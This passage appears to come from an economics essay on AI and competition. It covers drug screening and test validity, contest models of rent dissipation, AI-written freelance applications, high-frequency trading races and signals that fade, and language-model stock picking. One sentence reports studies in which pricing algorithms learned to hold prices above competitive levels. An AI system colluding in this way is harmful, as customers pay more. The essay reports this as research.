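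A consultancy based these estimates on analysts' forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Bristol Myers Squibb expected its psoriasis pill Sotyktu to become a blockbuster when it launched in 2022, but sales were only $291 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Academic studies of older drugs found a milder skew. Henry Grabowski and John Vernon estimated that the top tenth of drugs introduced in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s accounted for close to half the total value. Only about three in ten earned back the average cost of development. If drug values followed a Pareto distribution, Grabowski and Vernon's figures would imply a tail exponent of about 1.4 and Deloitte's about 1.2, not far from the 1.12 for startup exits.

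A drug's sales depend on how many people have the disease and what they or their insurers will pay, as well as on how well the drug works. So we can't infer from skewed sales how much a company would gain by making one particular drug slightly better. Obesity drugs made up 1 percent of the forecast value in 2022 and about 25 percent in 2025, so choosing the right disease can matter more than improving a drug for a less lucrative one.

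### What a better test is worth

For any disease, a drug company has to select compounds before it knows how well they work in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models this choice using a test's predictive validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their benefit in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it provides no information.

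Suppose test scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, and a company picks the candidate with the highest score. The expected true quality of its choice is

ρ × m(n)

where ρ is the correlation and m(n) is the average best score among n candidates, in standard deviations above the mean. With 100 candidates, m is about 2.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives an expected quality of 1.25, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 1.50. To reach 1.50 with the weaker test, the company would have to screen about 460 candidates, between four and five times as many.

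| Candidates screened | Quality at a correlation of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Screening a million candidates using a test with a correlation of 0.4 is about as good as screening a thousand using one with a correlation of 0.6. A better test also becomes more valuable as screening gets cheaper. For a company that already screens 10,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening 30 times as many, because each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

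Screening more candidates helps most when the test predicts quality well. Going from 100 candidates to a million adds nothing to expected quality when the correlation between test scores and quality is 0, about 0.9 when it is 0.4, and about 1.4 when it is 0.6.

Scannell and Bosley use a different measure of success. They ask what share of the selected candidates are good enough to succeed in patients:

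P(R ≥ r and Y ≥ y) / P(Y ≥ y)

R is a candidate's true quality, r is the standard it has to meet, Y is its test score and y is the score the company requires. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often increases this share more than screening ten times as many candidates does.

The follow-up paper, *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022), gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough and the company screens 10,000 for each one it selects. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of selected candidates that are good enough, from 5 to 10 percent. Screening 40 times as many candidates would have about the same effect. In the paper's financial model, raising the correlation by 0.1 is worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug the company launches.

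Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of candidates are good enough and each test passes the top tenth. A company using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, it screens 70. A second test can make the selection worse if it correlates closely with the first but hardly predicts what happens in patients.

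The model assumes that good candidates are rare, so it applies to early research better than to late trials, where many of the remaining drugs work. The main results use normal distributions. Scannell and Bosley also tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

They built the model to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though chemistry, DNA sequencing and screening became enormously faster. They argue that the best tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Good laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, led to safe and effective drugs that are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to look for more. Research then moves to diseases for which no good test exists.

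Two episodes in the history of drug research fit this explanation. In the 1930s, researchers found antibacterial drugs by testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals. Around 2000, companies screened about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and had less success. For hepatitis C, work on drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until scientists got the virus's genetic material to copy itself in cell cultures, which allowed them to screen compounds properly.

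But Scannell and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their theory, and stricter regulation could explain part of the decline. Predictive validity is also very hard to measure, because companies almost never give rejected drug candidates to people. Scannell has a financial interest too, since he sells consulting services to firms that commercialize such tests. The arithmetic is a strong reason to want better tests, but their explanation for the decline in research productivity is still a hypothesis.

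### How drugs found with AI have done

AI can improve the test as well as search through more candidates, and clinical trials give some idea of where it has helped. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that drugs from companies built around AI succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time in Phase 1 but only about 40 percent in Phase 2, close to the historical Phase 2 average.

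These rates come from small samples. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The Phase 1 result looks far better against the historical rate of 40 to 65 percent that researchers often cite than against the FDA's 70 percent. For Phase 2, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an industry average of 29 percent, from the data firm PitchBook. If the true rate for AI drugs were also 29 percent, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

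Newer data show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled drugs had a Phase 1 success rate of 75 percent over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. Phase 2 rates were about the same for both groups, and too few AI-enabled drugs had finished Phase 3 to analyze. This sample is also small, but IQVIA checked that each program had used AI.

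Phase 1 mostly shows whether a molecule is safe and how it behaves in the body, while Phase 2 shows whether acting on the chosen target, usually a protein, helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (the 2026 review) concludes that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules but does not yet reduce the risk that the biological idea behind them is wrong. Even the Phase 1 advantage may not come entirely from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI drug programs work on well-understood diseases, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems.

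Raising the Phase 1 success rate has a limited effect on how many drugs get through all three phases. If AI raises that rate from 70 to 87 percent and nothing else changes, about a quarter more drugs get through. A 100 percent success rate in Phase 1 would add only 43 percent, while the same rate in Phase 2 would triple the original number.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest candidate is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. It acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, so its designers already knew the target was a good one.

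Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test of whether AI can find new biology, because AI helped choose its target as well as design the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that higher doses brought greater improvement in a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients with a serious lung-scarring disease. Other candidates have done worse. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

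### Safety, rivals and patents

A drug can't go on sale until it meets the FDA's standard, so the payoff curve is flat at zero up to that standard and then jumps. A single safety problem can put a promising drug back on the flat part of the curve. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, which designs drugs with software, stopped work on its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Drug discovery leaves less room for many bold attempts because failed trials can harm people.

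Rival drugs raise the standard a new drug has to meet. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 used to be good enough, but only one in 10,000 is now that a strong competitor exists. With a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 candidates screened for each one selected, the share of selected candidates that are good enough falls from about 10 percent to about 2 percent. Where the existing drug is excellent and cheap, as it is for stomach acid, a slightly better drug may earn very little.

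A better drug can make a lot of money when the existing one leaves many patients only partly treated. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu. Some analysts think zasocitinib's sales could peak at $5 billion a year, about 17 times Sotyktu's sales in 2025, according to pharmaphorum. But that forecast assumes regulators also approve zasocitinib for other diseases, and people once had high hopes for Sotyktu too.

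Patents normally last 20 years from filing, so a company that keeps looking for a better version of a compound it has already patented uses up time when its sales would be protected. If a drug would have 12 years of protected sales, another year of work before launch has to raise annual sales by about 9 percent to break even, so the company wants an agent that can judge when more work is no longer worth the delay.

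Patents also weaken the incentive to build better tests. A company can patent a new compound and keep rivals from selling it, but much of the value of a new test reaches competitors when trial results become public or staff change jobs. Scannell and colleagues note that in March 2022 the ten largest contract research organizations, which run tests and trials for drug companies, were together worth about 7.5 percent as much as the ten largest drug companies. The market may therefore pay too much for searching through compounds and too little for learning which ones will work.

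For an AI agent that selects compounds, the quality of the test usually matters more than the number of compounds screened. If test scores have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, the best-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an expected quality of 1.54, compared with 1.95 for the best of a million. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increases the 10,000-candidate result to 1.93, nearly closing the gap. Screening more compounds helps more when people have already shown that a target works, as with zasocitinib, because laboratory tests then predict results in patients better. When the target may be wrong, screening more mostly finds compounds that are better at passing the test.

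## What happens when every contestant has equally capable AI

If every drug company buys the same AI for choosing compounds, patients may get better drugs, but no company gains an edge over the others. The same problem arises in any contest where the reward depends on rank. Economists have a simple model of how much contestants spend and how much of the prize is left after subtracting that spending.

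### The standard contest

Gordon Tullock published the model in 1980, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys its many uses, from lobbying and lawsuits to bids for the Olympic Games. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Nobody gets a refund for losing. A rival's expected net gain is

V × x/X − c × x

where x is its own effort, X is everyone's total effort and c is the cost of a unit of effort. One more unit raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it keeps adding effort until

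V × (X − x)/X² = c

If the rivals are identical, each supplies x = X/n. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by X gives

c × X = V × (n − 1)/n

The left side is total spending. The right side doesn't contain c, so total spending depends only on the prize and the number of rivals. When effort gets cheaper, the rivals buy more of it.

When two rivals compete for a $1 million prize, each spends $250,000, wins half the time and nets $250,000 on average. With ten rivals, they spend $900,000 in total and net only $10,000 each on average. Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a prize's value to the cost of competing for it.

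Now suppose that AI makes effort ten times cheaper.

| Which of the two rivals has AI | Chance of winning | Spending by each | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% each | $250,000 | $250,000 each |
| Only one | 91% with AI, 9% without | $83,000 | $826,000 with AI, $8,000 without |
| Both | 50% each | $250,000 | $250,000 each |

When both companies have AI, each puts in ten times as much effort as before and earns the same amount, before paying for the AI. Each still has a strong reason to buy it, because buying raises a company's net gain, before the AI's price, by $576,000 if its rival has no AI and by $242,000 if its rival does. If the AI costs $200,000, both companies buy it and end up with $50,000 each after paying the seller, when they could have had $250,000 each if neither had bought it.

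In the model, a company also earns less if it uses a limited agent when its rivals don't. If its agent gets half as much done per dollar as its only rival's, it nets $111,000 instead of the $250,000 it would net with an equally capable agent. With more contestants, a smaller disadvantage can make competing not worthwhile. If nine of ten contestants have equal costs and the tenth pays 12.5 percent more for effort, the tenth does best to stay out. A company far ahead has less to gain from a better agent. If its effort costs one-twentieth as much as its rival's instead of one-tenth, it nets only about $81,000 more.

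### How much of the prize disappears

Luck matters a lot in Tullock's model, where a rival that supplies a tenth of the total effort still wins a tenth of the time. In an all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins, and the losers don't recover what they spent. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) showed that the rivals' combined spending in such an auction equals the value of the prize on average, even with only two rivals.

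No predictable level of spending can last in such a contest. If both rivals spent $400,000, either could win for certain by spending a dollar more. So each has to choose at random, with every amount between zero and $1 million equally likely. A company that spends $300,000 against such a rival wins 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings equal its costs. The same is true of any other amount in that range, so neither side can do better by changing how much it spends.

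If only one side has AI that makes effort ten times cheaper, it can guarantee a win by matching the most effort its rival could sensibly make. That effort would cost the rival $1 million but costs the side with AI $100,000, so that side nets $900,000 from the $1 million prize. The reward for being first is therefore larger than in Tullock's model. Once one side has the AI, however, its rival gains nothing by buying the same agent, because the rival nets zero either way.

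Contestants spend less when effort has less influence on the result. If the chance of winning depends on the square root of effort in Tullock's model, two rivals together spend $250,000 instead of $500,000. So although lowering the cost of effort doesn't change spending, AI could still change it by altering how much effort influences the judges. Hillman and Samet found that contestants also spend less when they are cautious about losing money.

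Free entry pushes spending back up. In Tullock's model, each rival nets V/n², so companies keep entering until this profit falls to what they could earn elsewhere. If they could earn $10,000 elsewhere, ten companies enter the $1 million contest. Together they spend $900,000 and give up $100,000 in other earnings, a total equal to the prize. If AI handles most of the work, so that each company gives up only $100 by taking part, a hundred enter. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that overconfidence attracts still more entrants and that total spending can then exceed the prize.

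### Who benefits from the extra effort

Other people may gain from the competition even if the contestants lose. If two laboratories compete to develop a better battery and AI lets them do ten times as much research for the same money, drivers may benefit even though neither laboratory does.

In one version of the model in Corchón's survey, the prize grows with total effort. Suppose that each unit of effort costs $1 and adds 50 cents to a prize that starts at $1 million. Each of two rivals spends $500,000, the prize reaches $1.5 million, and each nets $250,000, the same as with a fixed prize. If AI cuts the cost of effort to 60 cents a unit, the prize reaches $3.5 million, but each rival still nets $250,000 because spending rises with the prize. Any gain to society has to come from value that the winner can't collect, such as knowledge that other researchers can use.

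If effort costs less than 50 cents a unit, each unit earns more than it costs, and neither rival has a reason to stop. A buyer in that position would want an agent that never stops at a good result. Real prizes can't grow forever, but a field could be in this position for a while after costs fall sharply.

Whitmeyer finds that firms competing in risky research put in more effort and make breakthroughs earlier than they would under the plan that maximizes their joint payoff. Because this comparison counts only the firms' payoffs, a large enough benefit to the public could still justify the faster pace.

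Contestants' effort can also burden people outside the contest. Suppose two companies bidding for a contract spend a total of $500,000 on documents, and someone else spends $50,000 checking them. If AI lets the companies produce ten times as many documents for the same money, and each document costs as much to check as before, the checking costs $500,000. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect this problem in hiring, where customized applications that are easy to produce can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right person.

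### AI-written job applications

Researchers have measured what happens in hiring when many contestants get the same AI. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people compete for short-term work. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, each with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to score how well each proposal addressed the job, and compared applications before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

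Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average price was $149. By 2024, the same improvement helped as much as a cut of about $15. The average score had risen by almost half, and proposals written with Freelancer's own AI tool scored more than twice the old average.

Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but employers filled almost the same share of jobs, so each application's chance of success fell by 55 percent. The average time spent on an application fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1. Multiplying by the number of applications suggests that applicants together still spent more time on each job, about 68 minutes instead of 43. This estimate is rough because the website didn't record usable times for many applications.

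Other changes may have contributed to the flood of applications, but the timing makes AI a convincing explanation for why good proposals lost value. Three extra points on the 18-point scale used to raise an applicant's chance of being hired by 30 to 40 percent. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT came out and fell to about 10 percent after Freelancer introduced its AI tool in April 2023.

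Before AI, the effort applicants put into proposals gave employers some useful information, because those who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After AI arrived, a well-targeted proposal no longer predicted good work. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information and found that the most able fifth of applicants would get 19 percent fewer jobs, while the least able fifth would get 14 percent more. When a contest helps buyers find the best supplier, equal access to AI can therefore leave everyone's spending much the same and make buyers more likely to choose a worse supplier.

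In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website's AI tool more closely. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access seems to have raised a worker's chance of getting a reply from an employer by about 5 percent, though this result depends on assumptions that may not hold. Across the market, the connection between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52 percent, starting in the first month. It weakened by 36 percent even for letters written without the tool, so careful writers who avoided AI also lost part of their advantage. The researchers found no change in total hiring.

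### How long a lead lasts

A month is a short lead, and companies that sell AI to anyone who pays will often keep leads short. But an AI company with no competitors might prefer to sell to only one side. In Tullock's example, a company with the only AI agent nets $818,000 more than it would if its rival had the only one. Two companies bidding for an exclusive license could therefore push its price up to about $818,000, while selling to both would bring in at most $483,000. If other AI companies offer similar agents, an exclusive license is worth much less, because the losing bidder can buy from one of them.

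Since AI agents are easy to copy, good ones needn't be as scarce as the best human lawyers. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent does better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, because rivals would pay for more computing. This would again be Tullock's contest, except that the rivals would spend their money on computing instead of salaries.

Early success can also produce advantages that a rival can't buy. When letters became less informative, employers on Freelancer gave more weight to workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation and getting a reply became 22 percent stronger. Workers who had won jobs before AI arrived therefore kept an advantage over newcomers with equally polished letters. Workers also did better when they spent longer editing the AI's draft, though most barely changed it.

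Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe another way for a lead to grow. As a company's agents work, they generate data that the company can use to improve all of them at once, so the company that starts first may improve fastest. The size of this effect in practice is still unknown. They also note that an agent's value depends on which agents other people buy. An agent might do especially well against a popular rival by exploiting its habits, so being the most common agent could become a weakness.

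### What collective limits can do

A company's net gain falls from $250,000 to $8,000 if it gives up AI while its rival keeps it. If both give it up, they lose nothing and save the price of the agent. Companies can therefore gain from a rule that makes them all give up AI, even though each would lose by giving it up alone.

The rule can limit effort without banning AI. Suppose the organizer of the $1 million contest limits each of two rivals to 100,000 units of effort, for example by restricting the length of their bids. At $1 a unit, each spends $100,000 and nets $400,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, each spends $10,000 and nets $490,000. Without the limit, AI wouldn't reduce their spending, because they would put all the savings into more effort. A cap on spending would be worse for whoever has to read the bids, since $100,000 would now buy ten times as much text.

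The organizer can also charge for effort. If AI lowers the cost of a unit of effort from $1 to 10 cents and the organizer adds a fee of 90 cents, effort returns to its old level. Each rival still spends $250,000, but $225,000 of that now goes to the organizer, who can use it to pay for checking the bids. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents that collect their pages. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to charge for posts or limit how often agents can act. Such limits need identity checks, because otherwise one person can get around them with ten accounts.

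Freelancer limits applications but sells larger allowances. During the period Cui and colleagues studied, free members could apply for 6 jobs a month, while those who paid $8.95 could apply for 100 and use the AI tool. This system may discourage the most careless applications, but it also lets the keenest contestants pay to exceed the free limit. Organizers can instead change the format, as stock exchanges do when they process orders in batches, or change who pays, as courts do with legal fees.

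The same reasoning applies to limits on the agents. If every contestant had to use a satisficer with the same threshold, nobody's chance of winning would change, but a company that used one alone could lose most contests. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar race in bargaining, where each owner gains by choosing a tougher agent than the other side's. If both owners choose agents that refuse to compromise, they may miss a deal they both wanted.

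Such a rule is hard to enforce. In Tullock's example, suppose both companies agree not to use AI but one secretly does. Its rival, unaware, still spends $250,000. The cheating company's best choice is to spend about $133,000, which wins 84 percent of the time and nets about $709,000 on average, or $459,000 more than keeping the agreement. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to be above about $918,000 to deter cheating. Checking whether an agent stops searching when it is supposed to is also much harder than counting pages or applications.

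The leader may not want a limit. Two equal rivals would both gain by tossing a coin for the prize instead of competing, since each would expect $500,000 rather than $250,000. But Corchón shows that a strong enough contestant prefers to compete. With two rivals, a company prefers this if its effort costs less than about 41 percent of the other's. Agreement should therefore be easier before anyone has a large lead.

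Some collective restraint also comes at customers' expense. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory and market studies in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which benefited the sellers.

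## Trading: speed races and signals that wear out

A trader can beat rivals by reacting faster to public news or by predicting prices better. Only the first trader to react profits from speed. Several traders can profit from the same good prediction, but each earns less as more of them act on it.

### How an old price starts a race

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share and earns the gap between its two prices. Suppose one is offering to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each when good news raises their value to £10.02. The offer is now stale, meaning it no longer reflects the news. Whoever buys the shares before the market maker withdraws the offer makes £20. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a second buyer gets nothing, even if its message arrives a millionth of a second later.

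In latency arbitrage (latency is the delay before a message arrives), traders race to buy at a market maker's outdated price before it can cancel the offer. If nine firms as fast as the market maker try to buy, it cancels first only one time in ten. It makes up for its losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so other investors pay for them.

The payoff curve in such a race is almost a single step. Suppose the fastest rival responds in 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). A firm that cuts its time from 150 to 101 microseconds still wins nothing. Cutting it from 101 to 99 wins the whole prize, and cutting it from 99 to 50 adds nothing unless the rival speeds up too. Firms have therefore built microwave links between cities and placed their computers next to the exchanges' computers.

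Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races, because they omit orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used all 2.2 billion messages, including failed orders, between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together, usually within about 200 microseconds, that nobody could have been reacting to the winner.

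The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average stock's trading day but made up about a fifth of trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both wins and losses.

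Winning a typical race was worth only about £2, and the 71,000 races on an average day were worth about £132,000 in total. A firm that had been losing every race by a microsecond would have earned about £33 million a year by becoming two microseconds faster, and the same amount by becoming a thousand microseconds faster.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth about £60 million a year in British stock markets and about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The world figure assumes that other markets resemble London's and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. Five billion dollars is less than 0.01 percent of the world's economic output. Steep payoffs can make firms compete fiercely over a small total, so a steep payoff alone isn't evidence that a field holds much of the economy's value.

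A program that competes in these races doesn't need to be a maximizing agent. Ten microseconds is too short to look for new strategies, so the program follows a fixed rule and stops when the trade is over. Engineers look for an advantage beforehand, through faster chips and shorter routes. Firms also have good reason to limit what such programs can do, since a faulty one cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012.

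### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed removing most of the reward for speed by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. Budish (2015) explains the steps in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*. Traders can submit, change or withdraw orders during each interval without seeing what others are submitting. At the end of the interval, the exchange adds up supply and demand and carries out every trade at the single price where they meet. Unfilled orders go into the next auction.

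In the earlier example, the market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel its offer at £10.00. If it doesn't, the nine firms that want its shares have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to about £10.02, so the market maker loses almost nothing. A lead of 10 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens once in 10,000 times. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent, or about £50 on a £1 million trade.

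*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) criticizes auctions for making everyone wait, including traders for whom waiting is expensive. Budish acknowledges this drawback, though few pension funds would notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

Another objection is that short intervals do little for slower traders. *Libra* (2019), which proposes a different way to match orders, supposes that two traders whose orders fall into the same batch are equally likely to win. If one of them is slower by d and the interval lasts L, the slower trader's chance of winning is

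(L − d)/(2L)

With a gap of 1 millisecond (a thousandth of a second) and an interval of 2 milliseconds, the slower trader wins only 25 percent of the time. To raise that to 49 percent, the interval must be 50 times as long as the gap. An interval of half a millisecond would be enough for the gaps of up to 10 microseconds that are common in London, but a trader 10 milliseconds behind would need half a second. The formula leaves out bidding on price, which protects the market maker whichever trader wins.

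That protection depends on having several bidders. In the model from *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), very frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast firm arrives in time, and that firm can buy at the stale price without competition. Even so, fast firms in the model earn less from their information than they do under continuous trading.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that when Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions to continuous trading in 2020, trading volume rose and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading. Taiwan's auctions had also been several seconds apart, rather than the proposed tenth of a second.

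In *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, Zhang and Ibikunle studied European rules that restricted trading in venues with hidden orders. After the rules took effect, more trading moved to very short auctions, and it became harder to trade without moving the price. But these auctions run alongside continuous markets, where traders can still race over stale offers, so the findings don't show what would happen if auctions replaced continuous trading.

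Major exchanges had not replaced continuous trading with batch auctions when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the idea. Batch auctions have grown in Europe as an additional option, while the American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Budish suggests that exchanges have held back because regulation is unclear, it is hard to get everyone to switch together, and some firms profit from the present system.

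### How signals lose their value

Most investors look for signals, which are patterns that help predict returns, rather than competing over microseconds. For example, shares that have risen over the past year have tended to keep rising for a while. The goal is alpha, the part of a return that the investment's risk doesn't explain. If a fund earns 12 percent in a year when investments with similar risks earn 9 percent, its alpha is 3 percentage points.

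A small improvement in prediction can be very valuable. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time." On even bets of $1,000 each, that would earn an average of $15 a bet. If each bet costs $10 to make, the profit is $5. Being right 51.5 percent of the time would earn $30 before costs and $20 after them, so doubling the edge quadruples the profit. Below 50.5 percent, the firm would do better not to trade, so its profit stays at zero up to that point and then rises in a straight line.

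An edge like this tends to shrink once other investors learn about it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 signals that academics had published. Compared with the years covered by the original study, returns were 26 percent lower between the end of its data and its publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. A signal that earned 10 percent a year in the original data would have earned about 7.4 percent between then and publication, and 4.2 percent afterward.

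McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as an upper limit on how much of the original return came from researchers picking lucky patterns. They attribute the rest of the decline to investors who read the research and traded on it. The decline after publication may not happen everywhere. A-Team Insight's *Testing an Assumption* describes a 2020 study by Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller that covered 241 signals in 39 countries and found a reliable decline only in the United States. It also cites a 2021 study in which signals faded more among large companies, whose shares are cheaper to trade.

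### Why more money earns less

Signals fade because trading on them moves prices. A fund that buys underpriced shares pushes their price up, so each additional dollar it invests earns less. A strategy's capacity is the amount a fund can invest in it before the profit disappears.

Suppose a signal earns 10 percent on the first dollar, and the return on all the money invested falls by 1 percentage point for every $100 million. A fund that invests $500 million earns 5 percent, or $25 million, which is the most it can make. If it invests $1 billion, it earns nothing. In general, the largest possible profit is

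a²/(4b)

where a is the return on the first dollar and b is how much the return falls with each additional dollar. A better signal that starts at 12 percent would bring in $36 million, so a 20 percent improvement in the signal raises profit by 44 percent. The payoff is convex in the quality of the prediction, but it flattens and then falls as the fund invests more. An agent that never stopped adding money would destroy the profit it was seeking.

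Jonathan Berk and Richard Green used this idea in 2004 to explain why investors in actively managed funds rarely beat the market even when the managers are skilled. Investors keep adding money to a good fund until its return after fees is no better than they could get elsewhere. If the fund in the example charges 1 percent a year, it grows to $2.5 billion, with $500 million in the signal and the rest in an ordinary index fund. Its fees then equal the $25 million the signal earns, so the manager gets the whole reward for skill.

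Funds with the same signal also have to share its capacity. The results below assume that each fund invests the amount that maximizes its own profit, given what the others invest.

| Funds with the signal | Total invested | Return | Profit per fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | 5.0% | $25 million |
| 2 | $667 million | 3.3% | $11.1 million |
| 10 | $909 million | 0.9% | $0.8 million |

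Finding a signal before anyone else is therefore worth about 30 times as much as being one of ten funds that know it. As in the contest model, a fund may need to buy the same AI as everyone else to keep up, but doing so leaves little profit.

### Whether AI makes signals fade faster

If many funds train similar AI models on the same data, they may find the same signals at about the same time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how this would shorten a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half of its alpha:

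h = ln 2/(θ + δ)

θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the additional rate due to AI. δ rises with the share of investors who use AI and with how similar their predictions are. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. With 70 percent of institutions using AI and a similarity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, they get a half-life of 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI.

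The 18-month figure results from these settings, not from measurement. Meng and Chen compare their model with simulated hedge fund returns, but they designed the simulation to match a fall in half-lives from about 60 to 18 months, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

If half-lives did fall that far, a fund that discovered a signal a year after its rivals would miss 37 percent of the signal's lifetime profit, compared with 13 percent at a half-life of 58 months. A fund that stopped looking for new signals would have only 25 percent of its original alpha after three years, instead of 65 percent. A satisficer might do better than that, because it would start searching again once its return fell below its threshold.

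Some people in the industry doubt that AI signals fade. Jacopo Credi, the technology chief of Axyon AI, told A-Team Insight that his company had not found strong evidence of decay in its own models, which combine many predictors and forecast returns over months. Axyon sells these signals and has not published the experiments behind this claim. When it tested a strategy on ten years of past data, returns were consistently positive until August 2024 and then dropped substantially. Credi would attribute the drop to conditions that suited the models less, but it could also be the start of decay.

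Cheap research by AI may also produce more signals that were never real. If a fund tests 10,000 useless patterns and accepts any that would occur by chance only one time in 20, about 500 will pass. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the scarce skill may therefore become checking signals rather than finding them. Drug companies have a similar problem when they screen more compounds with a weak test.

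### AI models that pick stocks

Language models are hard to test on past prices because their training data may include what happened next, so a model that appears to have predicted a crash may be recalling it. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found in 2025 that language models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before the end of their training. Telling the models to ignore later information did not solve the problem.

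In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) recorded a model's stock predictions before the outcomes were known. Starting in April 2025, they asked a leading American model to search the web every night and rate each stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large American companies. They then calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated stocks each morning and selling them the next morning. By January 2026, this hypothetical portfolio had gained about 50 percent, compared with 26 percent for the index.

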